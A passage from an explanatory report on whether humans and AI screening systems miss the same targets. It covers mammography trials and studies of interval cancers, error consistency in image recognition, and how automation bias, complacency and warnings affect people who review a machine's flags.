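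*MMVIAD* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models on video instead of still images. In its two-second computer-generated clips, the view moves about 120 degrees around an object, so a crack or dent may be visible only briefly. Models had to identify the object, detect any defect, classify it and determine when it was visible. Zhao and colleagues report that existing models performed far worse than humans, especially at classifying defects and determining when they were visible. On types of object absent from the training data, an open model averaged 45.0 across the four tasks, and 57.5 after special training, which put it ahead of GPT-5.4. That training used labelled defects on other objects, so the 57.5 overstates what a model could do after seeing only normal objects.

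It is harder to define what is normal in everyday scenes, because a street or a kitchen has no factory specification. *CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) collected 361 real photographs and screenshots from Reddit forums about confusing, irritating or unsafe situations, 309 of which contained something odd. Models had to describe the oddity without a hint. The best result, from GPT-4o with a multi-step prompt, was an F1 score of about 57%. When the models were told what was odd and asked to explain why, scores ranged from 81% to 91%. So the models mostly had the common sense they needed but often failed to apply it unprompted. They did better on surprising or dangerous oddities than on those involving spatial relations or a break in a pattern.

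These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may score higher. The test also favours people, because somebody had to notice each oddity before posting the picture, which leaves out anything that people overlook. An artificially high share of the images, 86%, contain an anomaly, so a model that expects one in every picture will usually be right.

### Expert intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein has made the best-known case that experienced people are good at noticing departures from the normal. In his account, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues summarise it, people carry a mental model of how a situation should look and develop. An anomaly is something that violates that model, whether or not it is statistically rare. Noticing an anomaly leads people to ask why they expected something else, and then to look for an explanation.

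Klein's most famous example is a fire commander whose crew was spraying water on what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The room was hotter and quieter than such a fire should have made it, and the water had little effect. The commander felt uneasy and ordered everyone out shortly before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The heat, the quiet and the small visible fire were each unremarkable, but the combination was abnormal. Simple anomaly detectors are worst at catching this kind of abnormality.

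The story shows that such intuitions occur, but not how reliable they are. In screening terms, it is a single hit. To estimate the commander's d′, researchers would also need to know how often a similar unease was followed by no collapse, and how often a floor collapsed without any such unease beforehand. People remember and retell the successes, so even a large collection of stories cannot supply those numbers.

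Controlled evidence is mixed. Experts outperformed ordinary people in *MMAD*, which fits Klein's view, but there were only three experts, and they knew they were looking for defects. In the studies of unexpected targets, experience helped police officers notice the gun on the dashboard but made no clear difference to whether radiologists noticed the breast mass. Klein's commander was trying to understand the whole fire, whereas the radiologists were searching only for lung nodules. Expertise may therefore help people notice departures mainly when their job leaves them free to consider the whole situation.

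Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist far more sceptical of intuition, agreed in a joint 2009 paper that intuition is trustworthy only where the environment is regular and people have been able to learn from prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters often find out within minutes whether they have misread a fire, but a radiologist or camera operator may never hear about a miss, so years of experience can make them more confident without making them better at noticing what is wrong.

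## Whether people and machines miss the same cases

Two screeners with the same miss rate can miss quite different cases. If a radiologist and an AI system each miss 10 of the same 100 cancers, the number that both miss could be from 0 to 10. A hospital that uses both needs to know this number, because it will send home the women whose cancers both miss.

The number depends on the two miss rates, m₁ and m₂, and on the correlation between the misses, r. If r is 0, the misses are independent, so knowing that one screener missed a case doesn't help to predict whether the other did. If r is 1, they miss exactly the same cases. From the definition of correlation for yes-or-no outcomes,

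share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

When both miss rates are 10%, m₁m₂ is 1% and the square root is 9%. Independent screeners therefore both miss 1% of targets, but at r = 0.5 they both miss 1% + 4.5% = 5.5%. The AI would catch 90% of the radiologist's misses if their misses were independent, but only 45% at r = 0.5.

A less accurate AI can therefore be more useful if its misses are independent of the radiologist's. If the radiologist missed 10% of targets and the AI independently missed 20%, only 2% would be missed by both.

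### Why misses overlap

Sometimes the image contains no evidence of the target, so a person or a machine could flag it only by luck. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that interval cancers, which cause symptoms after a negative screen and before the next one is due, make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. Radiologists overlooked some of them, but others appeared and grew quickly after the screen or don't show up on a mammogram. A different kind of image may reveal cancers that the mammogram doesn't show. In a Dutch trial the paper cites, inviting women for an MRI scan halved the rate of interval cancers.

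Other targets are visible but hard for any reader. Suppose that 10% of cancers are hard and 90% are easy, and that a radiologist and an AI each miss 73% of the hard ones and 3% of the easy ones. Each then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, they both miss the same 53% of the hard cancers and 0.1% of the easy ones. These shared misses make up 5.4% of all cancers, which gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the radiologist's misses and the AI's. A correlation of this size therefore doesn't mean that the machine works like a person.

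Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) found such shared difficulty in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, which compared an AI from the South Korean company Lunit with 1,258 British mammogram readers. The deliberately difficult test set contained 328 cancers, of which the average reader missed 17%. The AI failed to locate 13, and half of those were missed by at least 63% of readers. But the AI also made mistakes that most readers did not. For example, it gave a score of 7, below its threshold of 10, to a 17-millimetre area of distorted tissue that 91% of readers caught. Lunit funded the study but had no part in producing it.

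A machine can also learn to miss the same cases as the people who labelled its training data. If the labels come from radiologists' reports, every cancer that the radiologists missed is labelled as normal, and training lowers the scores of similar cancers. A test that uses the same kind of labels will not reveal this. If radiologists found 700 of 1,000 cancers, a machine that copied them exactly would find the same 700 and appear to have a sensitivity of 100%.

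Labels based on biopsies and years of follow-up avoid much of this, though not for cancers that are never found. Taib and colleagues ignored marks elsewhere in a cancerous breast because those places might have contained undiscovered tumours. Comparing misses alone can't separate omissions a network learned from its labels from cases that are hard for everyone. A direct test would be to train the same network twice, once with later-diagnosed cancers labelled as normal and once with them labelled as cancer, and then compare what the two versions miss.

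### How much the misses overlap in breast screening

Missed cancers can be measured unusually well in breast screening because researchers can follow women for years and learn which cancers the screen missed. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 454 women in Seoul who had survived cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. It compared the radiologists' original reports with the results of running Lunit's software on the mammograms.

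| | Radiologists found the cancer | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found the cancer | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

The AI missed 40% of the cancers and the radiologists missed 46%. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 85 cancers (19%). Instead, both missed 145 (32%), which gives a correlation (r) of about 0.54 between their misses. The AI caught only 31% of the cancers that the radiologists missed. Doctors found the 145 by other means, such as ultrasound and MRI, and some of these cancers were not visible on the mammogram. A hospital using only mammograms would not have known about these shared misses at the time.

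Cancers that only the radiologists found were more often in women who had had breast-conserving surgery (68%) than cancers that only the AI found (41%). Jung and colleagues suggest that radiologists may be better at recognising distortion left by surgery. This is doubtful, because the cancers were in the other breast.

A Dutch study gives a similar correlation for routine screening. *AI as an independent second reader* (2025) covers 42,236 mammograms, including 580 from women whose cancer was found at that screening or within four years. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, reports that one radiologist caught 46.9% of these cancers, the AI caught 48.6%, and together they caught 60.2%. If their misses had been independent, they would have caught about 73% together. The correlation between their misses was therefore about 0.50, assuming that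 the 60.2% includes every cancer flagged by either.

Two radiologists caught 51.7%, less than one radiologist combined with the AI. The comparison favours the AI, however, because the two radiologists' figure reflects their decisions after they had settled disagreements, and the combination with AI had no such step. The combination recalled 2,112 women, compared with 1,244 for the two radiologists, so it took 868 extra recalls to catch about 49 more cancers.

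British data show the same advantage before disagreements between readers are settled. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) counted a cancer as caught if either of two readers flagged it. Two people caught 55.7% of 723 cancers, while one person and Google's AI caught 65.4%. For interval cancers, the figures were 15.4% and 32.4%. Some of the gain came from flagging more women overall, but the share of healthy women flagged rose much less, from 8.7% to 11.8%. In the larger five-service study by Kelly and colleagues, a person and the AI together caught 231 cancers that two people missed, and missed 40 that two people caught.

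Human second readers look worse in these comparisons partly because they are not independent either. At four of the five services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that two readers agree more often when the more experienced one goes first. Hiding the first decision from the second reader might therefore provide some of the benefit that hospitals hope to get from AI.

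Little is known about what distinguishes the cancers that only people miss from those that only AI misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that the cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, compared with 21 millimetres for those people missed. The AI caught large tumours that people had overlooked, so it might be a valuable check, but the study had only 26 cancers and counted a cancer as a human miss if even one of several readers had cleared it.

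### Interval cancers that were visible and those that were not

Researchers test whether AI would have caught interval cancers by running it on the earlier mammograms that radiologists had cleared. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes one such study of three-dimensional mammograms at Massachusetts General Hospital. Lunit's software marked the right spot in 73 of 224 interval cancers (33%), compared with 84% of the cancers that radiologists had caught.

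The software's false alarms also overlapped with the radiologists'. It flagged 27% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, compared with 14% of those they had correctly cleared. The software may therefore be least reliable as a second check when a harmless case looks suspicious to people.

The Massachusetts team counted only marks in the right place, which makes a large difference. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the AI flagged 27% of interval cancers but marked the tumour itself in only 16%. The other flags would have pointed a radiologist to healthy tissue. Partly for such reasons, estimates of the share of interval cancers that AI could detect range from about 5% to 78%, according to UCLA Health's *AI may help identify breast cancers missed by mammograms*.

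Researchers have also tested whether AI finds only cancers that people could have seen. In *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), radiologists re-examined 148 interval cancers from a US hospital. They judged that 17% were reading errors and another 48% had shown minimal signs. About 30% had been invisible on the mammogram or absent when it was taken, and technical faults explained the rest. The AI flagged 90% of the mammograms with reading errors and 72% to 89% of those with minimal signs. Depending on the category, it marked the correct location in 35% to 68% of the visible cases and 0% to 50% of the invisible ones, though some categories were very small.

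*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper divide in Norway. Three radiologists looked for signs of 46 interval cancers on the earlier mammograms, knowing where each cancer had appeared.

| What the radiologists saw at the cancer site | Interval cancers | AI marked the right spot |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious signs | 8 | 5 |
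| Subtle signs | 10 | 5 |
| Non-specific signs | 9 | 5 |
| Nothing that warranted a recall | 19 | 1 |

The AI marked 15 of the 27 cancers that had left some trace and only one of the 19 that had left none. Most of the cancers that both the AI and the original readers missed were therefore ones that even an informed radiologist could not find on the image, so showing the same image to more readers would have done little to help those women.

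An earlier Norwegian study suggests that machines may sometimes detect signs that people cannot. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?* examined 120 interval cancers to which the AI had given its highest score. In 37 of them, the AI had marked the right spot although reviewers classified the mammogram as truly negative. Because the researchers selected only cancers with high scores, this result does not show how often AI finds cancers that reviewers cannot see. Some of the marks may also have been correct by chance. Where reviewers saw non-specific signs or none, the correct marks appeared in both X-ray views only 21% of the time, compared with 48% for clearer signs.

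Better software may not reduce the shared misses much. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version of one product gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had caught, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, down from 45.0%. This could be because the images show too little evidence of interval cancers, or because the software was trained on cancers that people had found.

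### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, tested what happens when radiologists use AI in real screening, which studies of old mammograms can't show. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up.

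| Measure | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The trial tested whether AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, which was 20% for interval cancers. The rate of these cancers with AI support was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Because the confidence interval lies below 1.20, the trial is good evidence against an increase of 20% or more. It does not establish a decrease, because the confidence interval includes 1.

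Sensitivity rose significantly with AI support, but mainly because screening found more cancers. The group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivities, they imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI support and 262 without. So with AI support, screening found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years.

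The trial shows very little about rare subtypes. Suppose one subtype accounts for about 5 of the 93 interval cancers in the double-reading group. If AI support doubled that number and changed nothing else, the total would rise to 98, a 5% increase that is well within the margin. A difference between 5 and 10 cases could also easily be chance. A programme could therefore pass this test and still have the kind of weakness that software has shown for particular tumour types.

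Excluding luminal A tumours, which usually grow slowly, the AI group had fewer interval cancers than the other group (43 versus 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive, without a statistical test. Sensitivity was higher in the AI group for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. The trial measured radiologists and software working together, so it does not show which cancers the software would have missed alone.

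### Error consistency in ordinary pictures

Vision researchers have a measure of shared mistakes that does not depend on how accurate the observers are. Geirhos and Meding (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, call it error consistency. It starts with the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and then corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

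Two observers who are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of images by chance, because both would be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they are instead both wrong on 5.5%, they agree on 91%, and their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Error consistency equals r when the two observers have equal error rates, as they do here.

Geirhos and Meding found that the mistakes of people and convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition, overlapped little more than chance would predict. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (2022) found a similar divide in pictures distorted with noise. Children as young as four made mistakes on the same pictures as adults, while the networks failed on different ones. People also became more consistent with one another as the noise increased. If the same holds for security footage,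 a second guard would help least on the poorest images.

Differences between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the correlations of about 0.5 in mammography. Many of the shared misses in mammography are cancers that left no trace on the image, whereas every test photograph showed an object that people could normally recognise. Mammography systems also learn from doctors' labels. The photograph studies predate today's vision-language models, which may make more human-like errors. An operator would therefore need to measure the overlap on each task rather than assume the low consistency found in these studies.

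### A second model as a check

Geirhos and Meding also found that the networks were remarkably consistent with one another, whatever their architecture. Adding a second network may therefore help less than its accuracy suggests. In a hypothetical example, two networks each miss 10% of targets, and their misses have a correlation of 0.8. Both networks then miss 8.2% of targets, so the second catches fewer than a fifth of the first one's misses. If the second network is replaced by a person who misses 20% of targets, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.2 with the first network's, the share missed by both falls to 4.4%. The person misses twice as many targets as the second network but catches more than half of the first network's misses.

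One plausible reason different systems make the same errors is that developers often train them on the same public images or build them on the same base model. In Kale and Bajwa's chest X-ray test, two related models both missed every collapsed lung, so combining them would not have caught any. But Lingshu, built on the same base model, found most of the collapsed lungs, so models with a common base do not always miss the same cases.

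Similar overall scores don't show whether systems miss the same cases. The Norwegian comparison of software versions reports AUROCs between 0.921 and 0.928 for four mammography systems tested on data from the national screening programme, and suggests that AI working alone may be approaching a ceiling. Combining two systems could beat that ceiling if they miss different cancers, but would achieve little if they miss the same ones.

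An operator can test whether two models tend to miss the same targets by running both on the same set of known targets and counting those that both miss. If each model misses 10% of 400 targets, the expected count is 4 if their misses are independent and 22 if the correlation between their misses (r) is 0.5, a difference that is easy to detect. For a rare kind of target with only 20 known examples, the expected counts are 0.2 and 1.1, so even a count of zero would not show whether the misses are independent.

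## Human review of what the machine flags

Organisations that use automated screens often rely on a person to catch what the machine misses. This assumes that the reviewer sees the cases the machine missed, judges them independently of the machine, stays able to recognise a target after months of working with it, and has the time and authority to act. A simple formula helps to test these assumptions:

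share of targets found = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀

Here a is the share of targets that the machine flags, h₁ is the share of flagged targets that the system finally reports, and h₀ is the share of unflagged targets that the reviewer finds anyway. The reviewer can make up for the machine's misses only if h₀ is high.

### What the reviewer gets to see

In serial review, a person checks only the cases the machine has flagged, so h₀ is zero. If each stage has a sensitivity of 90% and the two err independently, together they find 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of targets, fewer than the machine finds alone. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they find 85.5%, because the targets that reach the reviewer are then mostly easy ones. Even a perfect reviewer cannot raise the total above the machine's 90%.

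In parallel review, the person reads every case, and a flag from either the person or the machine counts. The table compares these arrangements for a million cases, 1,000 of which are targets. It assumes that the person and the machine each have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Cases a person reads | Targets found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
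| Machine alone | 0 | 900 | 49,950 |
| Person reads flagged cases only | 50,850 | 810 | about 2,500 |
| Person also reads 50,000 cleared cases chosen at random | 100,850 | 815 | about 5,000 |
| Person also reads the 50,000 cleared cases with the highest scores | 100,850 | 855 | about 5,000 |
| Person reads everything, and either can flag | 1,000,000 | 990 | about 97,400 |

Serial review cuts false alarms by 95% and raises the share of final alarms that are real from under 2% to about 24%. Parallel review finds far more targets, but it takes 20 times as much reading and produces 39 times as many false alarms. Its advantage shrinks if the reviewer and the machine miss the same targets. At a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, it finds 945 targets instead of 990.

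Reading a random sample of cleared cases recovers very few targets, because so few of those cases are targets. Reading the cases just below the machine's threshold recovers about ten times as many, if scores follow bell curves of equal width, but this amounts to lowering the threshold. It would still miss an atypical target that the machine scores as thoroughly harmless. In the MASAI trial, a person still read every mammogram, so its good results do not support serial review.

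A reviewer may also dismiss more than 10% of the flagged targets. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) describes a simulated baggage task in which 122 airport screeners used a software aid of varying accuracy that marks possible explosives. When only 30% of its alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets. A serial system whose machine flagged 90% of such targets would find only about 45% of them. Some airports avoid this loss by sending every bag with an alarm straight to a physical search.

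Reviewers may accept software that hides its own misses from them. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 students check simulated subway baggage with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. In one mode, the software hid every bag it judged safe. Students with the 70% aid disliked this mode because they knew it would hide 30% of the forbidden items. Students with the 90% aid gave this mode their highest trust ratings, although it still hid about 10% of the forbidden items and they had no way to find them. With only six students per group, most of the differences in trust were not statistically significant.

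### Automation bias and complacency

Reviewers who see every case may still not judge each one independently. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement. Reviewers can report something harmless because of a false alarm, or dismiss a visible target because there was no alarm. Complacency means checking too little because the machine is usually right.

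Complacency and automation bias can lead radiologists to miss the same tumour. A complacent radiologist glances at a mammogram the software hasn't marked and clears it. A radiologist with automation bias may study the tumour but decide that the software would have marked it if it were serious. Requiring more time per image might help the complacent radiologist but would do little for the one with automation bias.

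Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether it helps to read the image before seeing the machine's marks. Twenty people without medical training searched 1,000 mammograms under each of two conditions. Kunar had digitally added a cancer to 100 of the images. A red box marked the cancer in 60 of these and the wrong place in another 20, and the last 20 had no box. A quarter of the images without cancer also had a box.

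People missed 29% of the cancers when the boxes appeared with the image. When they gave an answer first, then saw the boxes and answered again, they missed 21%, with no significant change in false alarms. Most of the improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place. However, people missed more of the correctly marked cancers when they answered first (11% instead of 6%), possibly because they were reluctant to change their minds. An aid that marked nearly every cancer might work better if its marks appeared with the image.

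In another experiment, people could choose whether to see the boxes after answering. They asked for the boxes on only 34% of trials, and not significantly more often when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the boxes appeared automatically, though they also raised fewer false alarms. An optional aid may therefore do little for people who don't know when they need it.

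These experiments had no condition without an aid. An earlier study by Kunar and colleagues included one, and found that correct boxes reduced misses while wrong or absent boxes increased them. The participants in the later experiments were also much less careful than radiologists. In the answer-first condition, they averaged 1.3 seconds for the first answer and half a second for the second, whereas the English mammogram readers in the fatigue study took about a minute per case.

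The boxes might mislead people because they are bright and hard to ignore. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this by replacing them with text beside the mammogram. In four experiments with 152 people in total, the text indicated a cancer in 20 of the 30 images that had one and in 90 of the 270 that did not. Overall, people still missed more cancers when the software failed to report them, so the effect does not depend on an eye-catching mark.

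This over-reliance was stronger when the software labelled every image, including "Cancer Absent" on those it cleared, than when it labelled only the suspicious ones. People missed the fewest cancers when the software displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest. Designers who want people to keep searching should therefore consider leaving cleared images unlabelled. One version, which displayed "Cancer Likely" on suspicious images only, produced the opposite of over-reliance, and Patterson and Kunar could not explain why.

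### How a good aid makes people stop early

*Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that people search less when they trust an aid. In the study, 163 people looked for a T among Ls in noisy images, a third of which contained a T. One group worked unaided. For the other two groups, a red circle marked one letter in every image with a T and in half of the images without one. When a T was present, the circle marked it 75% of the time for one group and 25% for the other.

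| Group | Found overall | Found when the circle was on the T | Found when the circle was on another letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | 63% | – | – |
| Circle on the T 25% of the time | 67% | 84% | 62% |
| Circle on the T 75% of the time | 78% | 89% | 42% |

The aid's circles helped overall when they were reliable, but they made people much worse at finding the targets it had failed to mark. People with reliable circles found about 10 of every 25 such targets, whereas unaided people would have found about 16. People compensated well for the aid's mistakes only when it was usually wrong.

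Search times suggest that people with reliable circles stopped too soon. When there was no T and the circle was on an L, they searched for 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds in the unaided group. They also stopped sooner on images without a circle, after 3.5 seconds.

Stopping early was partly rational. After a searcher ruled out the circled letter, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20% with reliable circles and 43% with unreliable ones, compared with 33% for the unaided group. A good aid makes targets rarer among the items it hasn't marked, and this rarity produces the prevalence effect. The searchers may have been responding to those odds, but a security service that employs people to find what the machine misses needs them to keep looking.

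This was an online experiment with letters, and its targets were far more common than weapons or tumours. Incorrect marks may be more harmful when targets are rare. Kunar describes a letter-search study by Drew and colleagues in which such marks did more harm at 10% prevalence than when targets were common.

### Passport photographs and a baggage aid

Passport checks are a harder test of whether reviewers working with a machine can still detect rare targets. The target is an impostor, whose face does not match the photograph. In the first of three experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026), 94 people compared 192 pairs of faces, half of which showed two different men. For three-quarters of the pairs, they saw a prediction from a face-recognition model that was right about 93% of the time.

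People were more accurate overall with the predictions than without them, but on average no more accurate than the model alone. When the model was wrong, they did worse than people normally did without it. This comparison is rough, because the model was wrong on only 14 pairs, which may have been unusually difficult.

In the second experiment, 78 people each judged three sets of 40 pairs of faces, in which 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs showed different people. When these mismatches were rarer, accuracy did not change significantly, but people were more inclined to answer "match".

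The result on accuracy is weak evidence that the prevalence effect disappears when people work with AI. The 5% set had only two mismatches, and the model was wrong about one of them. Everyone saw the same pairs in each set, so one unusually easy or hard pair could hide a real effect. There was also no unaided group. People received no feedback and were not told how rare mismatches were, which may have weakened the effect, as in the experiments on feedback described earlier.

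In the third experiment, with 75 people, showing participants how similar the model rated the two faces raised accuracy by about one percentage point overall but did not help when the model was wrong. Kokje and colleagues also describe a study by Fysh and Bindemann in which people first worked with a model that was always right and received feedback on their answers. They then relied on it more and made more errors once it began to make mistakes. A reviewer who has seen a machine perform well for months may do the same.

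Professional screeners can resist a flawed aid better than this. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the airport group, analysed the results of 99 screeners who looked for bombs, guns and knives in 534 X-rayed bags. About a quarter of the bags held one of these. The aid searched only for explosives. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 false alarms. For one group, the false alarms were all on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third group had a mixture.

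Screeners found 90% to 93% of the bombs in every group, so they must have found at least about 10 of the 16 that the aid missed. Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners could not become complacent when only 48 of the 80 alarms were correct. The screeners' average trust rating was indeed low, about 3 out of 7.

But the share of knives that screeners missed was about 8 percentage points higher when wrong alarms appeared on the bags containing them. The aid, which was not built to look for knives, had drawn attention to the wrong part of the bag. Accuracy figures for explosives alone would not include these additional misses. Screeners in this group also didn't respond any faster, so distraction may explain the misses better than ending the search early. Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag with an alarm further, while screeners continue to check the images for all three kinds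 of weapon.

### Skill after months of assistance

A reviewer who seldom searches without help may also lose some of the skill needed to find what the machine misses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations performed before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

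If the doctors had become less skilled, relying on them as a safeguard would be much harder to justify. But the study only compared two periods, and something else may have changed at the centres between them. The patients may also have differed, which matters because the adenoma rate depends on how many patients have adenomas. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

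People can also learn to make the same mistakes as a machine. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had 175 students diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave the wrong answer on every sample with 40% dark cells, which made up a sixth of the total. After the AI was removed, students who had received no information about its accuracy still misclassified 19% of these samples, but only 3% of samples with the reverse ratio (60% dark cells). If reviewers learn a machine's mistakes by working with it, they will miss more of the targets it misses, even when reading alone.

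### What warnings can do

Vicente and Matute also tested a remedy by telling some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong and others that 80% were correct. When the AI was wrong, the first group made errors on 13% of samples and the second on 20%, compared with 29% for students told nothing. Describing the same accuracy as an error rate seemed to make people more cautious, though the difference between the two informed groups was not significant. The warning did not make students less accurate when the AI was right. In a later experiment, however, people given both a warning and AI advice still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

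Half of the samples in the first experiment showed the disease, so it provides little evidence about rare targets. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested warnings about the computer's marks in mammogram search. A mild warning that the marks could cause people to miss a cancer had no effect. A stronger warning, with an instruction to ignore the marks, reduced both false alarms and misses when half the images contained a mass. In the experiment closest to real screening, where 10% of images contained a mass, it reduced false alarms but not misses. Warnings are easy to add and may still be worth giving.

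### Does a richer pile of cases help?

A stronger defence of human review is that the machine makes targets more common among the cases people see, which should weaken the prevalence effect. Prevalence among flagged cases equals the machine's positive predictive value. In the million-case example, prevalence rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, and for the British mammography AI it rose from 1.7% to about 14%.

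Serial review, in which a person checks only the cases a machine flags, can find more targets than a person working alone, though fewer than the machine. In the original experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 30% of targets at a prevalence of 1% and 16% at 10%. Suppose a machine with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of about 92% raises the prevalence from 1% to 10%. If the reviewer's miss rate then falls from 30% to 16%, serial review finds 0.9 × 0.84 = 76% of targets, compared with 70% for a person reading every case without help and 90% for the machine.

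This calculation is optimistic, because the harmless cases that the machine flags are the ones that look most like targets, and these will often confuse people too. Higher prevalence also doesn't guarantee that people will believe the alarms, as the 2020 baggage study showed.

The same sorting makes targets rarer among the cases the machine clears. In the million-case example, prevalence there falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,500. Anyone who reads those cases knowing the machine cleared them has good reason to expect to find nothing and to search quickly.

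Airports already make targets less rare for screeners by adding digital images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes. According to Huegli and colleagues, these images and covert tests together raise the target prevalence that screeners experience to about 2% to 4%. The added images also let screeners learn what they missed, which real work seldom does. A hospital or camera operator could likewise add targets to the machine-cleared cases that people review, though none of these experiments tested whether this would help reviewers find the machine's misses.

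### Time and authority to act

In these experiments, people could always record the answer they thought was right, but real reviewers may not be able to. Suppose the staff in the million-case example have time to check only 25,000 of the 50,850 flagged cases. If they choose at random, they will see about 440 of the 900 flagged targets and recognize about 400 of them. Most of the targets they miss will be ones the machine had correctly flagged.

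A reviewer who suspects a case that the machine has cleared also needs a way to reopen it. Zhou's students could not do this in the mode that hid the safe bags. In one breast screening arrangement that Patterson and Kunar describe, a second reader settles any disagreement between the first reader and the AI. If the second reader wrongly sides with the AI, a cancer that the first reader found will go untreated. Hospitals should therefore record how often readers overrule the machine, how often a second reader reverses that decision, and which decision was correct.

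### Which targets gain and which lose

Automated aids help most with targets that are hard for people to detect but easy for the machine. The 2020 baggage study found large benefits for harder targets when the aid was accurate, but only small ones for targets that screeners already detected well. Zhou found that people added less as the aid improved. With simple "Danger" and "Safe" messages, d′ for the person and aid together was about 70% higher than for the aid alone when the aid was right 70% of the time, but only 11% higher when it was right 90% of the time.

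When the 90% aid also gave less certain messages, such as "Possible safe", students using it did worse than the aid alone (d′ of 1.87 compared with 2.56). They may have second-guessed correct advice. Each group had six students, and Zhou excluded one person for being less accurate than the aid, which makes the combination of student and aid look better than it might be in practice.

In the study by Moher and colleagues, people with the reliable aid found 89% of marked targets and 42% of unmarked ones, while unaided people found 63%. As a rough estimate, if those rates stay the same, the aid improves detection only for kinds of target that it marks more than about 45% of the time, and it harms detection of kinds that it marks less often.

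An aid can easily be above that level on average but below it for an unusual kind of target. Suppose that it marks 95% of ordinary targets but only 30% of the unusual kind, and that people without the aid find 63% of both. With the aid, they would find about 87% of the ordinary targets but only 56% of the unusual ones. If one target in 25 is unusual, overall detection rises from 63% to about 85%. A trial that reported only the total would not show that people had become worse at finding the targets that most needed a human check.

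## AI-assisted surveillance in use: recorded failures and legal duties

France tested AI on security cameras before, during and after the 2024 Paris Olympics, and evaluators assessed each kind of event the AI was meant to detect separately.

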